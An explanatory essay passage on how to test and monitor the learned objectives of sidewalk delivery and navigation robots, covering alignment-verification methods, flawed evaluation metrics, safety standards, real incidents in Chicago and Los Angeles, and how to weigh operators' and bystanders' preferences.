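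The method assumes that the robot always chooses the best behaviour under a reward function that is a weighted sum of the same features the person uses. Given this, Brown and colleagues prove that a tester can verify exact alignment in any of four ways: by reading the weights, by sampling the rewards of individual places, by asking for the total reward the robot expects from different places and actions, or by asking it to rank pairs of paths. In randomly generated grid worlds, tests based on the weights or on path comparisons were always correct.

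A robot can pass the test and still be misaligned if the test's assumptions are wrong. For example, a robot that learned to avoid stone borders instead of flowers can pass if all three beds have borders. Brown and colleagues suggest that a robot could use methods like those of Bobu and colleagues to detect missing features, then ask people about those features. The assumption of perfect planning can also fail, as it did on Crusher.

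The guarantee also covers only the environments in the test. A robot with a c of 6.5 would pass, but in a fourth courtyard with a 33 m detour, it would drive through the flowers when the gardener wanted it to go around. Brown and colleagues prove that two specially designed environments could cover every environment with the same set of possible situations and the same reward function. But the tester would need to be able to build any environment and see what the robot would do in every situation there, which isn't practical for a sidewalk robot.

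Tests have been less accurate when based on real people's answers than on simulated ones. In a simulated driving task, Brown and colleagues generated tests from preference comparisons. When software with a known reward function supplied the answers, the best tests were always correct, and one needed only six questions. In a pilot study with real people's preferences, the test was 72% accurate. Inconsistent human answers may explain the drop, but the pilot didn't isolate the cause.

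### Why access to the cost function matters

Testers who can only observe a robot's actions can't verify exact alignment. If a robot's c is exactly 6, for example, the direct route and the 30 m detour have the same cost, so the robot might take the detour during the test and drive through the flowers the next day. A tester who can read the costs will see the tie.

Brown and colleagues tried three ways of choosing where to observe the robot. The first used the places where a bad action would matter most, but many of its questions were redundant. The second used the paths that would best teach the reward function to a learner, and was nearly perfect in the grid worlds. The third used places derived from the inequalities that define alignment. It needed fewer questions but passed more misaligned robots.

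A navigation system's design affects how well anyone can check its objective. CREStE and STERLING compute costs for the ground, so an engineer can compare any two paths in a recorded scene without moving the robot. A navigation policy such as OmniVLA outputs a motion but no costs to inspect.

Serve Robotics, which runs more than 2,000 sidewalk delivery robots in the United States, has introduced a single learned policy to replace its hand-coded navigation rules (Rojas, 2026, *A delivery robot completes 99.2 percent of its route alone*). The company says the early rollout cut supervisor interventions by a third. The robots may be performing better while their objective has become harder to inspect.

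### What the usual measures miss

Most studies judge a robot by its routes. Suppose the gardener, whose c is 7, walks around the left side of the bed in the first courtyard, and three robots cross the same courtyard.

| Robot's route | Hausdorff distance from the gardener's path | Share of route on pavement | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 m detour on the right | 4 m | 100% | 1.0 |
| Straight through the bed | 2 m | 60% | 2.4 |
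| 40 m detour on the right | 16 m | 100% | 2.9 |

The Hausdorff distance gives the best score to the robot that tramples the flowers. The share of the route on pavement doesn't distinguish a sensible detour from an excessive one. Regret ranks the three routes as the gardener would, but we can compute it only because we know the gardener's c.

Seneviratne and colleagues use the Fréchet distance to measure how far a robot's path is from a human path, comparing the two in order from start to finish. The measure ignores speed along both paths, although they describe it as capturing timing. A robot that waits for a pedestrian therefore gets the same score as one that pushes ahead along the same line.

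Viswanath and colleagues partly solve the problem of equally good alternatives. Their planner proposes four different routes for each drive, and the researchers score the one closest to the human's. This avoids penalising a map for ranking another good route first. But a robot can follow only one route, and its first choice may be the worst of the four. Viswanath and colleagues also warn against relying on ratios of cost and length. A simple height map looked competitive by those ratios, although its routes were the farthest from the human ones, averaging 108 m away.

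The score also depends on which human drove. *PATH* compares a network's paths and speeds with those of aggressive and conservative drivers. The network's aggressive and conservative settings each came closest to the drivers with the same style and scored worse against the other group. A poor score can therefore just mean that the researchers chose a driver with different preferences.

Measuring the share of the path on preferred ground hides short violations. A 100 m route that crosses 1 m of flowers scores 99%. If the robot adds a pointless 100 m loop on pavement, the score rises to 99.5%, although the damage is the same and the trip takes twice as long.

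**Accuracy on held-out comparisons.** Suppose 20 out of 1,000 test comparisons involve flower beds. A reward network that gets all 20 wrong and everything else right is 98% accurate, but a robot using it to plan routes will drive through the flowers whenever that saves distance. Researchers could report accuracy separately for rare situations, but they would first have to know which situations matter. They also need to test what happens when a robot optimises the learned reward, as Tien and colleagues showed with simulated robots.

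**Regret.** If researchers don't have the person's weights and score the robot with the ones it learned, they will miss any errors in the learned weights. In the second courtyard, a robot with a c of 3 drives through the bed and has a perfect regret of 1 by its own costs, but a regret of 34 / 30, or about 1.13, by the gardener's. Even with the correct weights, a violation can look negligible on a long trip. If both routes include another 990 m of pavement, the regret falls to 1.004, though the robot crushes the same flowers. Reporting the difference in cost, which is 4 in both cases, avoids this problem.

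The meaning of **interventions per kilometre** depends on the supervisor's instructions. CREStE's operators enforced general preferences, while TravSUITE's stepped in only for imminent collisions or a lack of progress. Sivaprakasam and colleagues counted an intervention when the vehicle was about to enter lethal terrain or had committed to a route that would force it to double back to reach the goal. A drive through a flower bed would probably count as an intervention in CREStE's trials but not in the other two.

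California requires companies testing self-driving cars to report a similar figure, miles per disengagement. Knox and colleagues relay the criticism that this figure ignores how difficult the roads were, which software the car was running and how serious the avoided outcome would have been. A nervous supervisor who takes over early can lower miles per disengagement while raising miles per collision, so Knox and colleagues suggest reading the two figures together.

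Some companies instead report the share of distance their robots travel without human control. Rojas writes that delivery robots from the South Korean company Baemin covered 99.2% of their distance in Seoul without intervention. The other 0.8% comes to 8 m per kilometre, which could be one street crossing or several brief corrections.

A company that counts only remote takeovers would miss the help its robots get from people nearby. *Is Robot Labor Labor?* (2026) reports that staff quietly followed supposedly autonomous delivery robots along their routes. Passers-by help too. Rojas describes research on online videos in which seven pedestrians pushed a stuck robot.

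### What people can say about a robot among them

Geometric measures are especially weak around people, because comfort depends on how people feel. After a symposium in 2022, Francis, Pérez-D'Arpino and colleagues (2023), in *Principles and Guidelines for Evaluating Social Robot Navigation Algorithms*, set out eight principles for judging a robot:

- safety: it doesn't harm people, other robots or its surroundings
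- comfort: it doesn't cause annoyance or stress
- legibility: people can tell what it is trying to do
- politeness: it is considerate, for example by not cutting people off
- social competency: it follows local norms, such as which side to pass on
- understanding others: it predicts and accommodates what people are doing
- proactivity: it takes the initiative to resolve a deadlock, for example by inviting someone to enter a lift first
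- contextual appropriateness: it adapts to the situation

Francis and colleagues treat the first seven as objectives to optimise, with weights that depend on context. A hospital robot rushing an emergency drug to a doctor should give less weight to politeness than one delivering mail.

They recommend reporting several standard measures, including success, collisions, path length, jerkiness, closest distance to a person and time to collision. If a person is 4 m away and closing on the robot at 2 m/s, the time to collision is 2 seconds. The threshold for a good score depends on the place. In a small lift, for example, a robot may be unable to stay 1.2 m away from people, so coming closer is weak evidence that it behaves inconsiderately.

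Francis and colleagues consider ratings by the people who experience the robot the gold standard for measuring comfort and politeness. These ratings can reveal problems that the robot's sensors don't record, such as a movement that felt threatening at a safe distance. But they depend heavily on whom the researchers ask. People who know robots well tend to be more forgiving, and people change their behaviour as they get used to a robot. Some symposium participants described robots that had a good record around their developers and then collided with visitors. The developers had probably learned, without noticing, to keep out of the way.

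Questionnaires need testing as well. Researchers can give the same survey twice to see whether the answers are stable, and vary the order of the questions to reduce bias. Long questionnaires produce less reliable answers, and people are less willing to take part if researchers survey them often.

Laboratory studies let researchers repeat the same encounter with different planners, but participants may behave unnaturally. Studies in public places can reveal rare problems, but they are expensive and researchers can't repeat the encounters. Francis and colleagues therefore recommend eliminating bad policies in simulation first and surveying people once the robot is reliable. They also ask researchers to report the spread of results, because a good average can hide a few dangerous encounters.

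Researchers found no convincing way to show that one measure is better than another, and it is still unclear how to combine several measures. Surveys also miss people who aren't there. For example, pedestrians may rate a robot very highly for comfort just after it has driven through the flower bed of someone who is at work.

### Monitoring a robot in use

No test covers every street, so some checks have to continue after deployment. Francis and colleagues recommend active safeguards for real-world trials, such as a person ready to stop the robot, or separate software (a safety layer) that blocks unsafe actions.

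Software can also monitor whether the robot follows written rules while it drives. Suppose a rule says that the robot must always stay at least 1.2 m from people, and the robot's last three distance readings are 2.0, 1.5 and 1.3 m, so the margins are 0.8, 0.3 and 0.1 m. No violation has occurred, but the margin is shrinking, so the monitor can slow the robot down. The monitor can detect a violation as soon as it happens, but it can confirm that the robot kept the rule only after the trip ends.

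A monitor can't detect what the robot's sensors and classifiers miss, so it can enforce a distance from people but can't protect flowers that the software doesn't recognise. It may also cause problems. In a widely viewed video, one of Serve's robots repeatedly bumped into a man's mobility scooter. Rojas quotes the company's explanation that a safety system meant to predict people's intentions and give way had instead made the robot block the man's path.

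Engineers can use logs of interventions to find where a robot's objective is wrong, as long as the logs record the reason for each intervention. *CostNav* (2025) describes how remote operators help delivery robots at intersections and on blocked paths. An operator may take over as a legal precaution or because of a physical obstacle, even if the robot's objective is sound. A useful log would therefore include the robot's planned path, the operator's path and the operator's reason. Engineers can then use the two paths as a preference comparison, as FlowPilot's training shows.

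A lack of operator interventions is weaker evidence that the objective is right. Rojas describes operators in the industry taking over when a robot gets confused or stuck. A robot whose cost for driving over flowers is too low is neither confused nor stuck, so it can drive through a flower bed without asking for help. The operator may be watching another screen at the time, since Baemin's operators each supervise more than 20 robots, up from two or three at the start.

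### What safety standards require

Safety standards for mobile robots differ by use. A new US standard for industrial mobile robots, R15.08-3, sets out the responsibilities of companies that use them. It completes a three-part series, according to Automation World's *New ANSI Standard Completes Industrial Mobile Robot Safety Series* (2026).

ISO 13482 is the international standard for service robots, which work outside industrial settings. The current edition dates from 2014. In July 2025, ISO registered the final draft of a second edition for formal approval, and ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* lists that draft as in the approval phase.

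In a 2024 draft of the new edition, ISO limits the scope "primarily to human safety". The draft treats collisions as a hazard whose risk manufacturers must eliminate or reduce to an acceptable level. Manufacturers can still permit some contact, which the draft defines as allowed contact. The draft also has sections on speed control, sensing objects and the ground, navigation, and autonomous decisions.

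The draft excludes robots that travel faster than 20 km/h and sets no requirements for taking part in road traffic. It also leaves autonomous cargo transporters to a separate standard, IEC 63281-2-2, so it may not apply to some sidewalk delivery robots.

None of the draft's section headings concerns people's preferences about a robot's route. The closest are mental stress and people's awareness of robots, which could cover a robot that frightens someone by approaching unnoticed. The draft also defines hazardous surfaces, which include ground where a robot could roll over or slip and cause injury or damage. A flower bed might qualify if its soft soil could tip the robot over, but the definition doesn't cover the harm a robot does to flowers by driving over them.

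## Whose preferences should count when people disagree?

A robot can meet a safety standard and still behave in ways people dislike, and those people are rarely the ones it learned from. STERLING's operator was the paper's first author, and eight annotators supplied all of CHOP's comparisons. For *NaviSTAR* (2023), a system for navigating crowds, just over ten supervisors made 5,000 comparisons, and eight people, seven of them men, took part in the real-world tests. The robots' behavior affects pedestrians, property owners and people with disabilities, whose preferences may differ from the operator's and from one another's.

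Sidewalk delivery robots are a good test case because companies run them for restaurants and customers on ground that everyone uses.

### What went wrong on the sidewalk

Mark Chaney, a disability advocate with cerebral palsy, was the man on the mobility scooter in the widely viewed video of a Serve robot. The robot repeatedly swerved in front of him and then braked in West Hollywood on 12 September 2025. Chaney ran into it as he sped up to get around it, according to Disability Scoop's *A Delivery Robot Collided With A Man With Cerebral Palsy* (2025). Serve blamed the system that predicts what pedestrians will do and yields to them, and said the robot comes to a full stop as a fail-safe when it senses someone close by. The company expressed regret and promised improvements. Particle News reports that it also promised an accessibility council, which Chaney had asked for.

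This case comes closest of the recent ones to a failure of the objective. Serve's engineers had included yielding among the robot's objectives, but it is unclear from the company's statement whether the prediction was wrong or the planner used it badly. The fail-safe is more clearly a problem of values, because it is based on the assumption that standing still is harmless, and a robot that stops directly in front of a moving scooter is a hazard to the rider.

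Two crashes in Chicago had other causes. On 22 March 2026, a Serve robot drove through the glass of a bus shelter. Serve's chief executive said that three sensors had failed at the same time, which makes the crash mainly a perception failure. Two days later, a Coco robot hit another shelter. Coco said that dull light had made the glass hard to detect and that a remote operator had chosen to steer through the shelter (GRASP Lab, *Delivery robots still learning from ‘edge cases,’ scientists say*, 2026).

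Better sensors would have solved only part of Coco's problem. People wait in bus shelters, so a route through one is a poor choice even with no glass in the way. Coco has since told its operators never to take such a route. Operators' choices can therefore conflict with what the public wants, and a policy that learns from operators, as FlowPilot does, could copy their mistakes.

On Monday 31 August 2026, a runner filmed a cluster of Coco robots blocking a Chicago sidewalk (ABC7 Los Angeles, *Delivery robots clog up Chicago sidewalk after 'deployment error'*, 2026). CBS News' *Video of Coco delivery robot swarm in Lincoln Park goes viral* (2026) places the scene in Lincoln Park and describes residents' frustration over blocked sidewalks. Coco blamed a "sidewalk deployment error" and said several robots had changed route at the same time as they left their station for the day (ABC7 Chicago,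 *Delivery robots clog Chicago sidewalk*, 2026). The company said it had cleared them within minutes, corrected the routing behaviour and added safeguards.

If that account is right, the problem was how the robots were dispatched. Each robot's route may have been acceptable on its own. A cost function that scores one robot's path at a time doesn't account for the space a group takes up, so teaching each robot more about people's preferences would probably not have prevented the cluster.

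A wheelchair user blocked by a robot has the same problem whatever the cause. A councilmember in Glendale, California, saw a robot with a missing wheel blocking an accessible ramp, according to Restaurant Business' *California city presses pause on food delivery robots*. *Co-design Accessible Public Robots* (2024) cites research by Bennett and colleagues in which a robot blocked a curb cut (the short ramp between street and sidewalk) and kept a wheelchair user from leaving the street. It also cites Bhat and Zhao, who found that people with visual impairments described service robots as "dangerous" and "unfamiliar".

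Robots can also help some of the same people. Gioino (2026) reports in *Your delivery robot will now offer the blind real-time, on-the-ground eyes* that Coco arranged in April 2026 to send data about sidewalk obstacles to users of the BlindSquare app.

### Two very different counts

Coco and Serve reported "just a handful" of safety incidents over nearly 30,000 miles (48,000 km) of sidewalk travel in Chicago in 2025, according to Government Technology's *Food Delivery Robots Shatter Bus Shelters in Chicago*. Josh Robertson, a resident, collected far more incident reports. Robertson's petition asks the city to pause the robots until it publishes findings on safety and disability access, holds a public hearing and sets clear rules. By 8 December 2025, the petition had more than 2,350 signatures and over 350 people had submitted incident reports, according to Axios' *Some Chicago residents want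 to pause delivery robots* (2025). Robertson later put the number of reports at around 850.

Nobody has checked all of these reports, and a petition against the robots attracts people who dislike them. But even if only a tenth of the first 350 were accurate, that would be 35 incidents. The two counts also cover different things, since the petition's form accepts reports of obstruction, while a company may not log a safety incident when its robot makes someone wait or step into the road.

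People can disagree even about whether a robot injured someone. Government Technology describes a 33-year-old man who said he tripped over a Serve robot while trying to catch a bus and needed stitches and a tetanus shot. Serve replied that the person had walked away with no visible marks, but it later processed a claim.

### Permits, pauses and bans

Chicago approved its pilot programme in 2022, and about 100 robots now operate there. The city requires companies to report injuries, according to CBS News, and two city departments review monthly reports from Coco and Serve. In December 2025, the city added a category for robot complaints to its 311 service line. The pilot will end after May 2027 unless the city council extends it.

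When delivery robot companies wanted to cover the whole of Chicago's 1st Ward, its alderman, Daniel La Spata, surveyed residents. The survey drew roughly 500 responses, according to Briefly's *Large Area of Chicago Bans Delivery Robots After Resident Outcry*, which takes the figure from Block Club Chicago. WBEZ reports that 83.7% of respondents strongly disagreed with the plan. People chose whether to respond, so the result may overstate opposition in the ward. La Spata blocked the expansion but let Coco keep its existing service area. The robots are still spreading elsewhere in Chicago. In December 2026, Serve expanded to three South Side neighbourhoods with more than 48,000 residents, according to CBS News' *Serve Robotics expands food delivery robot service to Chicago's South Side* (2026).

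Glendale's city council asked staff to draft two proposals on delivery robots, one for a pause and one for regulations and fees, according to LAist's *Delivery bots*, although Restaurant Business reported the 3–2 vote on 31 March 2026 as a moratorium. In July the council rejected an immediate moratorium and voted 3–2 to develop a citywide pilot. To inform that decision, city staff met the robot companies and surveyed 38 businesses, according to Butcher's *Council Votes to Implement PDD Pilot Program*. The 13 restaurants using the robots rated the robots' usefulness at 7.5 out of 10. Butcher mentions no equivalent survey of pedestrians.

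In August 2026, Culver City approved a delivery robot pilot with three votes in favour and two recusals (*City Council Meeting Summary, August 10, 2026*, 2026). Los Angeles already issues permits and is reviewing its programme. A Los Angeles City Council motion (2025) called for the review to address effects on pedestrians and disability access. Jackson, Wyoming, banned the robots in February 2025. Smith, in *Town Council prohibits automated delivery robots*, reports that the vote was unanimous and that councillors considered the town's streets and sidewalks too narrow for them.

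Permits in Los Angeles, Santa Monica and West Hollywood cover matters such as operating areas, parking, insurance and accessibility. These rules limit where a robot may go and who pays for damage, but the company decides how the robot weighs a pedestrian's convenience against on-time delivery.

### Operators and bystanders

There are good reasons to let the operator make that decision. The operator knows the errand and how urgent it is. One person's preferences are also easier to learn and test than a crowd's, since measures such as regret need a single cost function to compare against. And the public knows whom to hold responsible when something goes wrong, as when Chicago made Serve and Coco pay for the broken bus shelters.

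A robot that learned from every passer-by would also be easy to sabotage, because someone who wants robots gone could teach it to stop at every corner. In December 2025, three Serve robots in Chicago were found flipped over, according to city records.

The operator also represents people who benefit from the deliveries. Serve told Glendale's council that it had made 20,000 deliveries there since January 2025, supporting 182 local businesses. It counted these as 20,000 fewer car trips, which assumes that every order would otherwise have gone by car.

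The argument for counting bystanders' preferences is that the robot can harm them without harming the operator. In the second courtyard, driving through the flower bed saves the operator 20 m of travel but damages the gardener's flowers. If the robot learns only from an operator who doesn't care about flowers, its cost function will give that damage no weight. But a gardener who isn't affected by the extra travel might send the robot around the bed however long the detour is.

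Bystanders also can't opt out. A customer chooses to order from a robot, but Chaney was only trying to travel along a public sidewalk. Bystanders therefore have a strong claim to set the limits on how a robot treats them, while the operator chooses the errand and makes the remaining trade-offs.

### How people differ

Bystanders also differ in how they want robots to communicate, according to a user study described in *Robot Navigation in Risky, Crowded Environments* (2023). Some participants saw no point in explaining their intentions to a robot and expected it to adapt to them. One participant thought speech would be convenient but that a robot constantly explaining its route could get annoying.

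Li, Eisenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Accessibility for Whom?*, used an online image survey to compare how users of canes, walkers, mobility scooters, manual wheelchairs and motorised wheelchairs perceive sidewalk barriers. They turned the results into profiles for personalised maps and routes, so the "accessible" route can differ from one person to another. But the survey covers barriers to people's own travel, not how much room each group wants from a moving robot.

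Preferences also differ between cultures. A policy trained on SCAND, for example, could learn to keep to the right and then do so in a country where people keep to the left.

### Averaging paths and averaging costs

When annotators disagree about which side of a bollard a robot should pass, averaging their paths can steer the robot into it, but averaging their costs avoids this problem. Suppose half the annotators assign a cost of 2 to the left-hand path and 4 to the right-hand path, the other half assign the reverse, and everyone assigns 100 to hitting the bollard. The average cost is then 3 for each side and 100 for hitting the bollard, so the planner can choose either side but won't choose the middle.

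Averaging people's preferences can still lead to a choice that harms a minority. Suppose a robot has to wait at a crossing and can stop either on the curb ramp or beside a wall, where it would narrow the sidewalk a little. Of the 20 people who pass, 19 are walking and one uses a wheelchair.

| Where the robot waits | Cost to each person walking | Cost to the wheelchair user | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
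| On the ramp | 10 | 60 | 12.5 |
| Beside the wall | 13 | 13 | 13 |

A planner that minimises the average cost makes the robot wait on the ramp. If the wheelchair user's cost for a blocked ramp were 600 instead of 60, the average cost of waiting there would rise to 39.5, and the robot would wait beside the wall.

Pooled preference comparisons can miss how much a choice harms one person. If 20 people each choose the place that is better for them, and only the wheelchair user rejects the ramp, 95% choose the ramp whether that user's cost is 60 or 600. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to their answers gives the ramp a higher reward by ln(0.95 / 0.05), or about 2.9, in both cases. Fitting one set of preferences to everyone treats the wheelchair user's answer as an occasional mistake. Any system that pools answers from different people, as CHOP does, runs this risk.

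Averaging people's costs requires putting them on the same scale, and comparisons usually don't provide enough information to do that. Doubling all of one person's costs doesn't change which path that person likes best, but it doubles their influence on the average. Researchers could set the cost of a metre of clear pavement to 1 for everyone, but that would assume that an extra metre is equally bad for a jogger and for someone who finds walking painful.

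### Profiles and personalisation

A robot can also keep a separate cost function for each group or place. This works well for choosing whether to pass on the left or right, because the robot only needs to identify the country it is in. Profiles for people with different disabilities are harder to use, because a camera may recognise a mobility scooter but can't detect chronic pain. Each profile also needs its own data, and dividing ten annotators among Li and colleagues' five groups would leave two per group. When the robot meets a jogger and a wheelchair user together, two profiles apply, and it again needs a way to combine them.

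Personalisation takes this further by learning from a single user. In *Learning Personalized Human-Aware Robot Navigation Using Virtual Reality Demonstrations* (2022), 24 people without robotics expertise, 13 men and 11 women, showed a robot in virtual reality how they wanted it to move around them. In virtual reality, the resulting controller outperformed both the dynamic window approach and a planner with standard social costs in several respects. When participants saw it run on a real robot, they rated it on average 4.5 out of 5 for comfort and 4.3 for how well it reflected their preferences.

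Learning from one person's demonstrations suits a robot that shares a home with that person. A sidewalk robot meets each stranger for only a few seconds, which is too short to collect demonstrations. It could instead learn the preferences of its operator or customer, or translate spoken or written requests into cost function weights. Someone still has to decide which request the robot should follow when two people ask for opposite things.

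### A floor under everyone's preferences

Designers can set a floor, a minimum standard of treatment that no preference may override. In terms of costs, the planner would

minimise the average cost, subject to: cost to each person ≤ limit

With a limit of 50, the robot in the example can't wait on the ramp, no matter how many pedestrians would prefer it to. This limit still requires costs on a common scale. A physical limit is easier to write into a permit and to check because it doesn't need that scale. Chicago's robots already have one such limit, a top speed of 5 mph (8 km/h).

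Suppose a rule requires a robot to leave at least 0.9 m of clear width on a sidewalk 1.8 m wide. A robot 0.6 m wide complies if it keeps to one edge, because 1.2 m remains clear. But if a second robot of the same width keeps to the opposite edge, only 0.6 m remains between them, although each would comply on its own. To prevent a cluster like Coco's, the rule has to apply to all the robots together, including those of rival companies.

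A floor is a hard constraint, so it needs a fallback for when no path satisfies it. Chaney's collision shows why that fallback can't always be an immediate stop. A ranked list of rules could require the robot to first move out of an approaching person's way, if it can do so safely, and then stop.

Choosing the floor again raises the question of whose preferences count. *Co-design Accessible Public Robots* cites Thomasen's warning that rules for robots in public places may help some people while restricting others' access. A robot that waits beside the wall leaves the ramp clear for a wheelchair user, but it may block a blind pedestrian following the wall with a cane.
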